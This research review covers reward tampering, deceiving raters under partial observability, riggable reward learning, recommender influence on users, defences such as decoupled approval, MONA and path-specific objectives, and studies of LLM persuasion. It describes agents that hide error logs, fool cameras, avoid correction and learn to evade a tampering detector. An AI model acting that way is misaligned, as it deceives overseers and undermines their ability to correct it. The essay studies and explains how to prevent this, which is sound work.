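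Training may never lead an agent to influence the person who rewards it, even if the agent would gain by doing so. The robot hand, for example, had to end up in front of the object at least once before anyone could reward it for being there.

Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule incentives out. If no path leads through a variable, the agent has no incentive to influence it as a means to reward, however capable the agent becomes. This guarantee depends on the diagram being complete. For example, a diagram of the robot hand that left out the camera would have shown no problem.

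### Three ways to corrupt a reward

Everitt and colleagues call it reward tampering when an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Their examples fall into three types:

| Type | On the grid | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the reward function | The agent flips the settings | A game-playing agent uses a software bug to set its own score |
| Feedback tampering | The agent avoids the user, who would correct the settings | An agent writes itself a false update from its manufacturer |
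| Falsifying the inputs | The agent covers its camera with pictures of diamonds | A self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived |

The first two affect the reward function, one directly and the other through the people who train or correct it. Everitt and colleagues treat them together. The third leaves the reward function intact but gives it false information. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical, although some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets players run their own code from inside the game.

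On a third version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the software calculates its reward from the same view. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. But the fake diamonds keep it from seeing where it is going, so it has some reason to keep the view clear. If the reward came from a separate camera, the agent could fool that camera without blocking its own view.

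The robot hand combined two of these types. It falsified what the rater saw, and her mistaken feedback then trained the reward predictor.

Everitt and colleagues don't count every unwanted way of earning reward as tampering. If an operator rewards clicks and the recommender responds with clickbait, the reward function, the feedback and the inputs may all be working as designed, and the operator has rewarded the wrong thing. A recommender that changes its users so that they click more is harder to classify.

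### Learnable and exploited user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans study this case with their own diagram. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for interests that the records don't show.

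Let Aₓ be the recommendation at step x, Sₓ the record of clicks and θₓ the user's interests. The reward Rₓ depends on how the record changes from Sₓ to Sₓ₊₁. A recommendation can change her interests, which affect her next response:

Aₓ → θₓ₊₁ → Sₓ₊₂ → Rₓ₊₁

This path ends at the reward for the following recommendation, so it exists only for a long-horizon recommender.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if, at some step, the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests, meaning that it can influence them and would get more reward by doing so. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on later interests.

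Researchers can test for exploitation in a simulation by switching off the rule that makes users' interests change with what they see, then retraining the recommender. They can't do this on a real platform, because no group of real users has interests that stay fixed regardless of what they see.

The second definition also includes some harmless behaviour. In the earlier example, a user tires of what she sees. A myopic ranker ends up alternating between her topics, but if posts had no effect on her interests, it would keep showing her favourite. Its behaviour differs between the two cases even though it is only responding to her boredom. Requiring that the tampering also be learnable excludes the myopic ranker, but not a long-horizon one that varies its posts to keep her interested. She might well be glad of the variety. The definitions identify influence that benefits the agent, but we still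 have to ask whether that influence is covert or goes against what the user would endorse.

### Is the user the reward function?

Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. They consider this an existing case of reward tampering if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms are meant to serve useful content. This makes intuitive sense because the user seems to act as the reward function, deciding whether each recommendation earns a reward.

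Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree. In their model, the reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks into numbers, and the recommender never alters it. The user is part of the environment, so changing her is "transition tampering", named after the transition function T.

The same numbers fit both descriptions. In their simulation, the recommender can raise a strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.40 to as much as 0.75, while the rule "one point per click" stays the same. But we could define a function that gives the expected reward for showing her a post, with her interests as its settings, much like the Θ values on the grid. Under that definition, the recommender has changed the function's value for a left-wing post. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as tampering with a reward function depends on which part of the environment we interpret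 as the reward function.

The disagreement is still about more than labels. On the grid, the user wants diamonds whatever the agent does, so there is a correct setting to restore. A feed has no such setting, because the user's interests depend partly on what it has shown her. Kasirzadeh and Evans also note that several proposed remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden settings do not influence the next state. In a recommender, the next state records the user's clicks, so her interests must influence it if the recommender is to learn anything about her.

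The answer also depends on what the operator wants. Suppose a company wants to serve useful content and treats clicks as evidence of usefulness. A recommender that gets more clicks by changing its users has weakened that evidence, which is feedback tampering. If the company wants only clicks, the reward still measures what the company intended, so the recommender hasn't tampered with the feedback, though it may have manipulated the user.

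Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore seem right about where engineers should look for the problem, since inspecting the code that counts clicks would not reveal it. The opposing view better explains why a rising number of clicks can stop indicating what a company's users find useful.

### When an agent can choose what it learns

Some systems are supposed to find out what people want while they are already acting. In that situation, an agent may be able to steer the answer towards a goal that is easy to achieve. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that would prevent this:

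- A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy has no effect on the expected result, meaning the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities.
- A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, or at least the probability of each one, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker earns 10 points if that is the goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1.

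Suppose first that the parents always agree, and that either answer is equally likely. The correct career is then a fact about the family and doesn't depend on which parent the child asks, so the process is uninfluenceable.

Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent they ask, so the process is unriggable, but it is not uninfluenceable. If the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on which parent they ask and isn't fixed beforehand by facts about the family.

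Finally, suppose the child already knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is now riggable, because the child can choose the goal by choosing a parent. Asking the mother leads to 10 points, and asking the father leads to 1.

If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, the child still asks her and ends up with 9. Asking the father would have left the child a point better off under either goal, with 10 instead of 9 as a banker and 1 instead of 0 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never gives up reward in this way if its learning process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, the agent would do so under some relabelling of the rewards.

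A feed could be riggable in the same way. Suppose a service asks each new user, after a week, to choose gossip or lectures by pressing one of two picture buttons, and then serves her choice from then on. Gossip brings 6 clicks per visit and lectures bring 5. After a week of mostly gossip, 80% of users choose gossip, while after a mixed week, 40% do. The gossip-heavy week therefore leads to an average of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8 clicks per later visit, and the mixed week leads to 5.4. A system trained on those later clicks has an incentive to show mostly gossip in the first week, although the buttons were meant to let users decide.

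Making a reward process unriggable isn't enough to prevent manipulation. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it earns the reward if the other side wins instead. White and black remain equally likely to be the side whose victory is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by pressing the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

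Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This offers limited reassurance, because the two processes reward the same behaviour. The uninfluenceable counterpart of the chess example would also reward losing on purpose.

The researchers tested the career example on a grid using Q-learning. The father stood one square from the agent and the mother two, and the agent lost 0.1 points for every move. An agent that reached a career square without asking anyone counted each goal as 50% likely. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared each agent with one that pursued whatever she would say.

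| What the agent expects | What it learns to do | Reward by its own count | Correct reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and becomes a banker | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

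The second row is the most worrying for systems that rely on human feedback. The agent can predict that either parent would answer "doctor", but it scores higher by its own measure if it never receives that answer, so it can influence what it learns by avoiding correction.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. But Christiano and colleagues found that when they instead collected all their feedback at the start, the agents exploited gaps in the reward predictor. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Feedback during training corrects such faults, but it also lets the agent's behaviour affect what people teach it later.

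Even an uninfluenceable process doesn't protect people from every kind of pressure. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent may still benefit from learning about the user's goals faster, so it might, for example, interrogate her forcefully.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The robot hand's raters were trying to reward the right behaviour, but they couldn't see all of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and judges the agent's behaviour by its expected value under that belief. The training software assumes that she saw everything, so it trains the agent to maximize how good its behaviour looks to her (J_obs) instead of how good it is (J).

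They define two errors. A policy's overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which the rater thinks its behaviour better than it is. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the average amount by which she thinks it worse. These lead to two kinds of failure, both judged against the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent increases E⁺ and looks better.
- Overjustification: the agent reduces E⁻, but its true performance is worse.

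Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur if three conditions hold: the same events always look the same to the rater, the truly best policy is not among those that look best, and the trained policy is one that looks best.

The proof relies mainly on the identity J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻, which holds for any policy. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. In the first case the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and in the second it meets the definition of overjustification.

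We can apply this to the robot hand with invented numbers. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, a real grasp is worth 1 point, and the rater believes every apparent grasp is real. The rater then values honest attempts correctly, at 0.6 points on average. Blocking the camera always appears to earn 1 point but is actually worth 0. Training therefore favours blocking, which raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.

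A more suspicious rater wouldn't solve the problem, because she couldn't tell honest attempts from blocking and would discount both equally. If she believed only half of all apparent grasps, honest attempts would look worth 0.3 and blocking 0.5, so blocking would still look better. The white lines worked because they made a blocked view look different from a grasp.

Suspicion does help in one of the paper's examples, in which an agent installs software and the rater reads a log. The agent can hide the error messages from a failed installation, so the log shows nothing about that step. A rater who assumes that the agent skipped the step rates this higher than a visible error, so the agent learns to hide errors. But a successful installation leaves a message, which gives the rater reason to suspect that silence means a hidden failure. If the rater is suspicious enough, the agent no longer benefits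 from hiding errors. Lang and colleagues calculated the level of suspicion at which this happens, and their simulated agents switched behaviour at exactly that point.

A rater who is too suspicious can cause overjustification, in which the agent does unwanted extra work to show that it did the task. For example, a successful software installation normally produces no message. If the rater suspects that silence means the agent skipped the installation, the agent produces a long log that she would prefer not to read. Similarly, a robot might waste time holding every cup up to the camera before putting it away.

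Knowing exactly what the rater believes doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose two events look identical to her, and she considers them equally likely. If one is worth 10 points to her and the other 2, the agent can learn only the average, 6, from her feedback. Her feedback would be the same if the events were worth 100 and −88, so even an unlimited amount of it can't distinguish the two cases. An agent that guesses wrongly may pursue the worse event.

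This analysis assumes that the rater's goals stay fixed and only her information is incomplete. That holds for the robot hand, because its raters wanted a real grasp throughout. The assumption fails when a feed gives someone a new taste. She may judge the feed accurately by her new standards, in which case there is no error for the mathematics to measure.

### Where language enters the proofs

None of these proofs requires the agent to have language. In the diagrams, an action can be anything with effects, such as stepping on a tile or recommending a post. The parents in the career example speak, but their answers are represented in the mathematics as two distinct signals, which could equally be coloured lights. Human language might still matter to the designers, since Armstrong and colleagues note that a rule such as "ask a parent" needs a definition of asking and of parents.

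Lang and colleagues had language models in mind, and their examples use written logs. But their proofs assume that what the rater observes depends only on the state of the environment, not directly on the agent's actions. The researchers deliberately exclude agents that report on their own performance, such as one that manages someone's savings and tells her they are growing when they are not.

An agent can gain by misleading the person who rewards it because its actions affect her judgement, and her judgement affects its reward. This is true whether or not the agent can speak. With language, it could also influence what she believes by telling her things directly. The robot hand had to put itself in front of the camera to deceive its raters, whereas an agent that can talk might only have to claim that it is holding the object.

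## Objectives and training methods that aim to remove the incentive

White lines stopped the robot hand from fooling its raters, but only because somebody had noticed the problem. A more general remedy would change the training so that an agent gains nothing by influencing the people who judge it, even if nobody is watching for this. In a causal influence diagram, this means removing the paths from the agent's actions through a person to its reward. The available methods remove different links, and with each one the agent also loses something useful.

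### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

An agent normally gets feedback only on what it has just done. If an action tampers with the feedback, the agent never receives an honest judgement of that action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, cut the link between an action and the feedback on that same action. At each step of their method:

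1. The agent draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action k, the query, from the same policy.
3. A supervisor scores how good k would be in the current situation, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. The agent receives this score, which action a may have corrupted, and adjusts how likely it is to choose k.

In the version for policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the policy's parameters φ directly, the update rule is

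φ_new = φ + α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α is the step size, d̃ is the score as the agent receives it, and the last term is the direction in which changing the parameters makes k more likely in state s. If k always equaled a, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning from approval.

The guarantee rests on the assumption that tampering affects all queries equally. The received score must be the true score plus an amount that depends on the state the agent has brought about, but not on the query. In an invented example, the supervisor scores working at 1 and tampering at 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever score comes next:

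| Action taken | Score if the query is "work" | Score if the query is "tamper" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary agent gets feedback only on the action it took, so it compares a score of 1 for working with 10 for tampering and learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that tampers half the time receives an average score of 6 when it requests feedback on working and 5 when it requests feedback on tampering. Working averages 1 point more than tampering however often the agent tampers. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumption, the added amounts cancel out on average and the expected update is the same as with untampered feedback.

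Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for queries about those same actions. If tampering added 10 only when the query was "tamper", the decoupled agent in the example would receive an average of 5 for tampering and 1 for working. Training would still favour working if the agent tampered less than 10% of the time. They suspect that their method may often work for this reason even where the assumption is false, but they leave the proof to others.

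Because of this weakness, decoupling protects better against a general inflation of ratings than against a shift in preferences. The paper's opening example is a personal assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy. The assumption holds if the assistant makes the user rate everything more generously, but it fails if a feed makes a viewer fonder of gossip, because her approval then rises for gossip and not for lectures.

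### A world where feedback can be pushed around

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world for testing such methods, in which the agent's feedback takes the form of physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents a number. If the agent pushes one block, it corrupts the next score, and pushing the other corrupts all later scores. The blocks can stand for a person whose judgement the agent can influence.

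In Uesato and colleagues' main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent received ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
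|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row received its rewards directly, so it had nothing to gain from the blocks. Its 6% probably comes from accidental contact. The better of the two decoupled agents matched that figure.

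The penalty for detected tampering failed because a penalty leaves the incentive to tamper in place and adds an incentive to avoid detection. The detector, a neural network, worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, ending 98% of that agent's episodes. But an agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

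These results come from favourable conditions. The supervisor was a program that had learned from the true rewards, and it answered queries over roughly 100 million steps, which no human could do. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions she never sees the agent carry out. Each result averages only two training runs, although most methods varied little between runs.

### Planning one step ahead, with an overseer who looks further

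Most of the reduction in tampering occurred even without decoupling. All the approval agents were myopic, because the supervisor's approval already accounted for long-term consequences. Without decoupling, they still tampered when they happened to pass a block, but they did not go out of their way to reach one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximizes an immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how good the step is for the future. An action gets no credit for later rewards that it brings about by changing later states. For example, a recommender that annoys a partisan with opposing posts would get no credit for the extra clicks that follow. It would show those posts only if the overseer approved of them at the time.

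The agent then cannot discover a good plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of its steps. This is a serious drawback in tasks where people want the agent to find strategies they would not have thought of.

Myopia can also encourage influence that a longer horizon would prevent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which earns more immediate reward but makes users distrust later recommendations. A myopic system therefore chooses clickbait that a system planning far enough ahead would avoid. They note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In principle, an overseer could solve the problem by disapproving of clickbait, but she would have to foresee the loss of trust.

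The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. Suppose a company replaces the overseer with a model trained to predict how much a user will click next month. The recommender is still myopic, but habit-forming posts now get a high score immediately, so the incentive returns. The music recommender described earlier similarly adds the value of a future listening habit to each item's score.

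Finally, context swapping is meant to remove the incentive that arises when a company chooses between trained versions by their long-run results. Myopic training does not affect this incentive.

### Three ways to stop an agent from rewriting its goal

Other methods let the agent plan ahead but change how it evaluates its plans. Everitt and colleagues analyse three of them, using the grid where the software initially rewards rocks although the user wants diamonds.

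**Judging by current preferences.** At each moment, the agent evaluates all future states with its current reward function. At time k, it maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over later times t, where Θ_k denotes the settings at time k. This removes the link from future settings to reward, so the agent gains nothing by changing the settings to favour both rocks and diamonds.

However, new settings would change what the agent does later. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to preserve its current settings, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its current settings would guide all its future actions. It neither seeks nor avoids correction, and on the grid it ends up collecting diamonds. But it might act inconsistently, for example by carrying rocks into the goal area and removing them after a correction.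 It also has no reason to protect good settings from accidents.

In **direct learning**, the agent treats what the user wants as a fixed but hidden fact, and her corrections as evidence about it. Its reward depends on that fact, which it cannot change, so its only reason to influence her corrections is to make them more informative. On the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible. But the agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how her corrections relate to what she wants. Designers have to specify this relationship, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

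With **counterfactual feedback**, the agent estimates what goal the user's feedback would have indicated if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It pursues that goal regardless of what the user actually says, so its actual behaviour does not affect the goal. This method requires a good causal model of how people give feedback, and it can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, even if events have given the user a good reason for it.

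Everitt and colleagues treat tricks like the robot hand's as a separate problem because such tricks falsify the reward function's input. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from a camera image. A hand that blocks the camera may still estimate internally that the object is on the table. This works only if the reward function can correctly interpret the agent's beliefs.

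### Why most of these do not transfer to feeds

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for reward tampering cannot simply carry over to recommenders. The proofs that these remedies work require the reward settings, or the data from which the agent learns them, to be "private", meaning that they affect the world only through what the agent does. Unlike a program's settings, a user's interests cannot meet this condition, because they also affect what she clicks on.

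The problem is clearest for objectives based on current preferences. A recommender that gets one point per click already applies the same rule to every future click, so freezing the rule doesn't remove the incentive. The recommender can still get more clicks by changing the user's interests.

Direct learning also wrongly assumes that the user's wants are fixed and the agent only has to discover them, when a feed can change what its user wants. Counterfactual feedback comes closest to being usable, because an operator could estimate what a user would like if she had seen a neutral feed. The safe-shift penalty uses estimates of this kind. But the operator then needs a model of how people's tastes develop, and must decide which feed counts as neutral.

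### Ignoring one path to the reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a training method that can be used when the user is part of the agent's environment. Designers mark part of the state as "delicate", such as the user's opinions. The agent can plan any distance ahead, but it gets credit only for effects on its reward that do not pass through the delicate part. The training process calculates this credit by evaluating later rewards as if the delicate part had developed as it would under a reference policy.

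In the first section's example, with γ at 0.9, a long-horizon recommender scores video B at 57 and video A at 50, so it shows B. Viewers watch B for only 3 minutes, but it gives them a taste that lengthens later visits from 5 minutes to 6. If the designers mark taste as delicate, the recommender counts the visits after B as 5 minutes each. B's total then falls to 3 + 0.9 × 5/(1 − 0.9) = 48, and the recommender shows A.

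The method makes the agent indifferent to changing people, which is weaker than making it careful not to change them. If a third video held viewers for 5.1 minutes today and also gave them the new taste, the recommender would choose it and change their tastes as a side effect. The designers must also know enough about cause and effect to separate the paths. If the designers of a teaching program marked a pupil's interests as delicate, the program would get no credit for making her curious about mathematics.

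### Which preferences should judge the change?

Choosing a reference policy involves an implicit value judgment about whether a feed should serve the tastes a user had before, has now or would have developed without it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this choice with dynamic-reward Markov decision processes, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. The states S and actions A are as before. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" a person can be in, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, so an action can change both the world and the person. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another.

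If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, there is no dispute about which policy to choose. Otherwise, the situation is what they call "normatively ambiguous", and somebody must decide which reward functions count.

In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist until the exposure stops. By his original preferences, each exposure is worth −100. By the preferences it gives him, each is worth +100. If doing nothing counts as 0 either way, three exposures in a row are worth:

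- −300 by Bob's initial preferences
- +300 by his final preferences
- +100 by the preferences he has at each moment, since he objects only to the first

The system should leave Bob alone if his initial preferences are the standard, but convert him if his final ones are. More information about how satisfied he is would not show which preferences to use, because he sincerely holds each set at the time.

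The initial preferences depend on when the system starts, so using them may be less safe than it seems. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would try to revive his interest if he lost it. This matters for real feeds because users may have spent years with earlier rankings before anyone records their "initial" preferences.

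In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet, he will dislike it. His initial preferences therefore favour influence that makes him miserable.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximize. The table shows what the system would do under each one for Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and for Derek, who starts out ambitious.

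| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Can lock in old preferences |
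| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Cannot aim to improve on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system does not alter how her preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Overlooks long-term harm |
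| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers select | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection | Designers must decide who is right |
| ParetoUD | Everyone the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come closest to optimising real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove that this objective can favour influencing the user when the horizon is long enough. In a simple setting with two possible reward functions, this happens whenever changing the person leads to a higher long-run average reward than is possible without changing them.

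The last notion in the table, the paper's own proposal, limits the system to "unambiguously desirable" policies, meaning those that every reward function the person could come to have rates at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these, the system picks one that can't be improved according to one reward function without getting worse according to another. The system could still influence people in ways that all their possible selves would welcome. In Bob's case, any exposure makes things worse by his original preferences, so the system can only do nothing.

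Another of the paper's examples casts doubt on whether a ninth rule could do better. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She wants the nudge when she is energized but not when she is tired. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Yet many people would side with the energized Diana, whom the nudges produce, and with the original Bob, and no rule based only on the mathematics can give both answers.

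A fuller description might separate Bob's case from Diana's. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism cannot directly express what someone thinks about the change itself. Bob may be horrified by the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, while Diana, even when tired, may wish she had more energy. These are second-order desires. The definition of manipulation used here also relies on them, since it depends on what a person would endorse. Including them in the formalism would not settle what to do when a system changes those desires too.

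### Limiting influence without removing the incentive

Some proposals from 2026 assume that systems will influence people and try to limit that influence. *Constructive Alignment* sets an influence budget, which caps the change a system may cause at each step and in total but doesn't remove any of the causal paths through which the system can cause it.

The simulated partisan clicks on left-wing posts with a probability of 0.40, and each opposing post she sees multiplies that probability by about 1.055. Suppose a budget lets the recommender raise it by at most 0.05 in total. Two opposing posts raise it to about 0.445, and a third would exceed the budget. A long-horizon recommender would still show her two, because it would then get about 12.7 clicks over thirty posts, compared with 12 if it showed her none. Without the budget, it would get between 14 and 15. The budget reduces the harm considerably,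 but the recommender still uses as much of the budget as it can on the change that brings in the most clicks, whether or not she would welcome that change.

The budget also needs a measure of how far someone's preferences have moved. *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. A new taste in music might change someone's clicks more than a much more important change in values would. Surveys can also mislead, because the wording of a question can change the answer. In research the paper cites, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die.

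Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, oppose one incentive with another. Their recommender has two modules:

- One earns 1 point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses 1 when she rejects it.
- The other earns 1 point when she avoids content and loses 1 when she uses the service for too long.

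The researchers tested it only on simulated users, whose choices combine a habitual system with a planning system, weighted by a parameter β. In the simulation, for example, a brief session has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which has harmful after-effects. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user and compared the results with a recommender whose two modules both maximized engagement.

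When most content was addictive, the engagement-maximizing recommender left most users in a state the researchers classed as addicted. Adding the opposing module reduced their number, but many users eventually left the service altogether. The best version, in which both modules learned from every interaction, kept more users alternating between the service and healthier activities. Livella and colleagues report that this substantially reduced addiction without sacrificing engagement, although their extended abstract gives no percentages. Some addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

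Neither module measures what the user wants. The first is still rewarded for drawing her in. The second penalizes long sessions whether or not she regrets them, so it would discourage a viewer who is happily learning Spanish from a series as much as one who wishes she had stopped.

### Do the methods depend on the channel?

These methods treat an action mathematically as anything that has effects, so in principle they apply to posts, rewards, movements and sentences. For example, making the self-driving car described earlier treat the other driver's response as fixed would remove a causal path from its objective, as path-specific objectives do for a feed. The car would lose its incentive to merge in front of her to slow her down, but also its incentive to back up at an intersection to let her go first.

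These methods are easier to apply in some channels than in others. Several require a baseline in which the system does nothing. A feed can approximate this with random or chronological posts, though neither is entirely neutral. A car in traffic has no such option, because it influences other drivers even if it stops. Approval-based training requires actions that a supervisor can judge, such as whether a robot should go to the kitchen. A supervisor can hardly judge whether it should turn one motor slightly faster.

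Myopic methods rely on the fact that a single action, such as showing one post or giving a one-cent reward, usually does little, so an agent that cannot plan a sequence has few opportunities to change anyone. Uesato and colleagues warn that this protection weakens when the agent chooses high-level actions that each start a long series of smaller ones. A single choice could then set off all the steps needed for tampering, and an agent that looks only one action ahead would still have a reason to make it.

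## What language adds to these channels

A system that composes text can fit a whole argument into one reply, so it can try to persuade someone in a single action, while a feed would need many posts. Researchers usually measure language models' influence by assigning a model a position to argue for, then comparing people's opinions before and after they talk to it.

### How far a conversation moves people

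The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. On average, the models moved people 9.4 points towards the assigned position. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

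Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. These percentages imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by 10 or slightly more, so about two-thirds of the effect didn't require a conversation. A feed could show people the same message if somebody had posted it. The other third may not all come from the models' ability to respond, because the conversations also gave people more to read.

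*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders. Participants chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes and did not know whether their partner was human. The table gives the shift in opinion on the same 100-point scale, relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
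|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All but the first group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, study their own earlier conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. After eight hours of this, these debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

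Another experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The model increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the influence wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

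### More claims rather than closer tailoring

The models' lead seems to come from how much they write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and they did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

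Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. In the 2025 experiments, prompting one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

Information about the listener made much less difference. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and trained others on personal details such as age and party. Personalization added only 0.43 points on average, which weakens the argument that language is dangerous mainly because a system can fit it to each person. However, even without this information, every model could read and answer what the participant had just written. A long list of claims is also more likely to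 include one that addresses her particular doubt. The researchers can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that a long list makes a case look strong.

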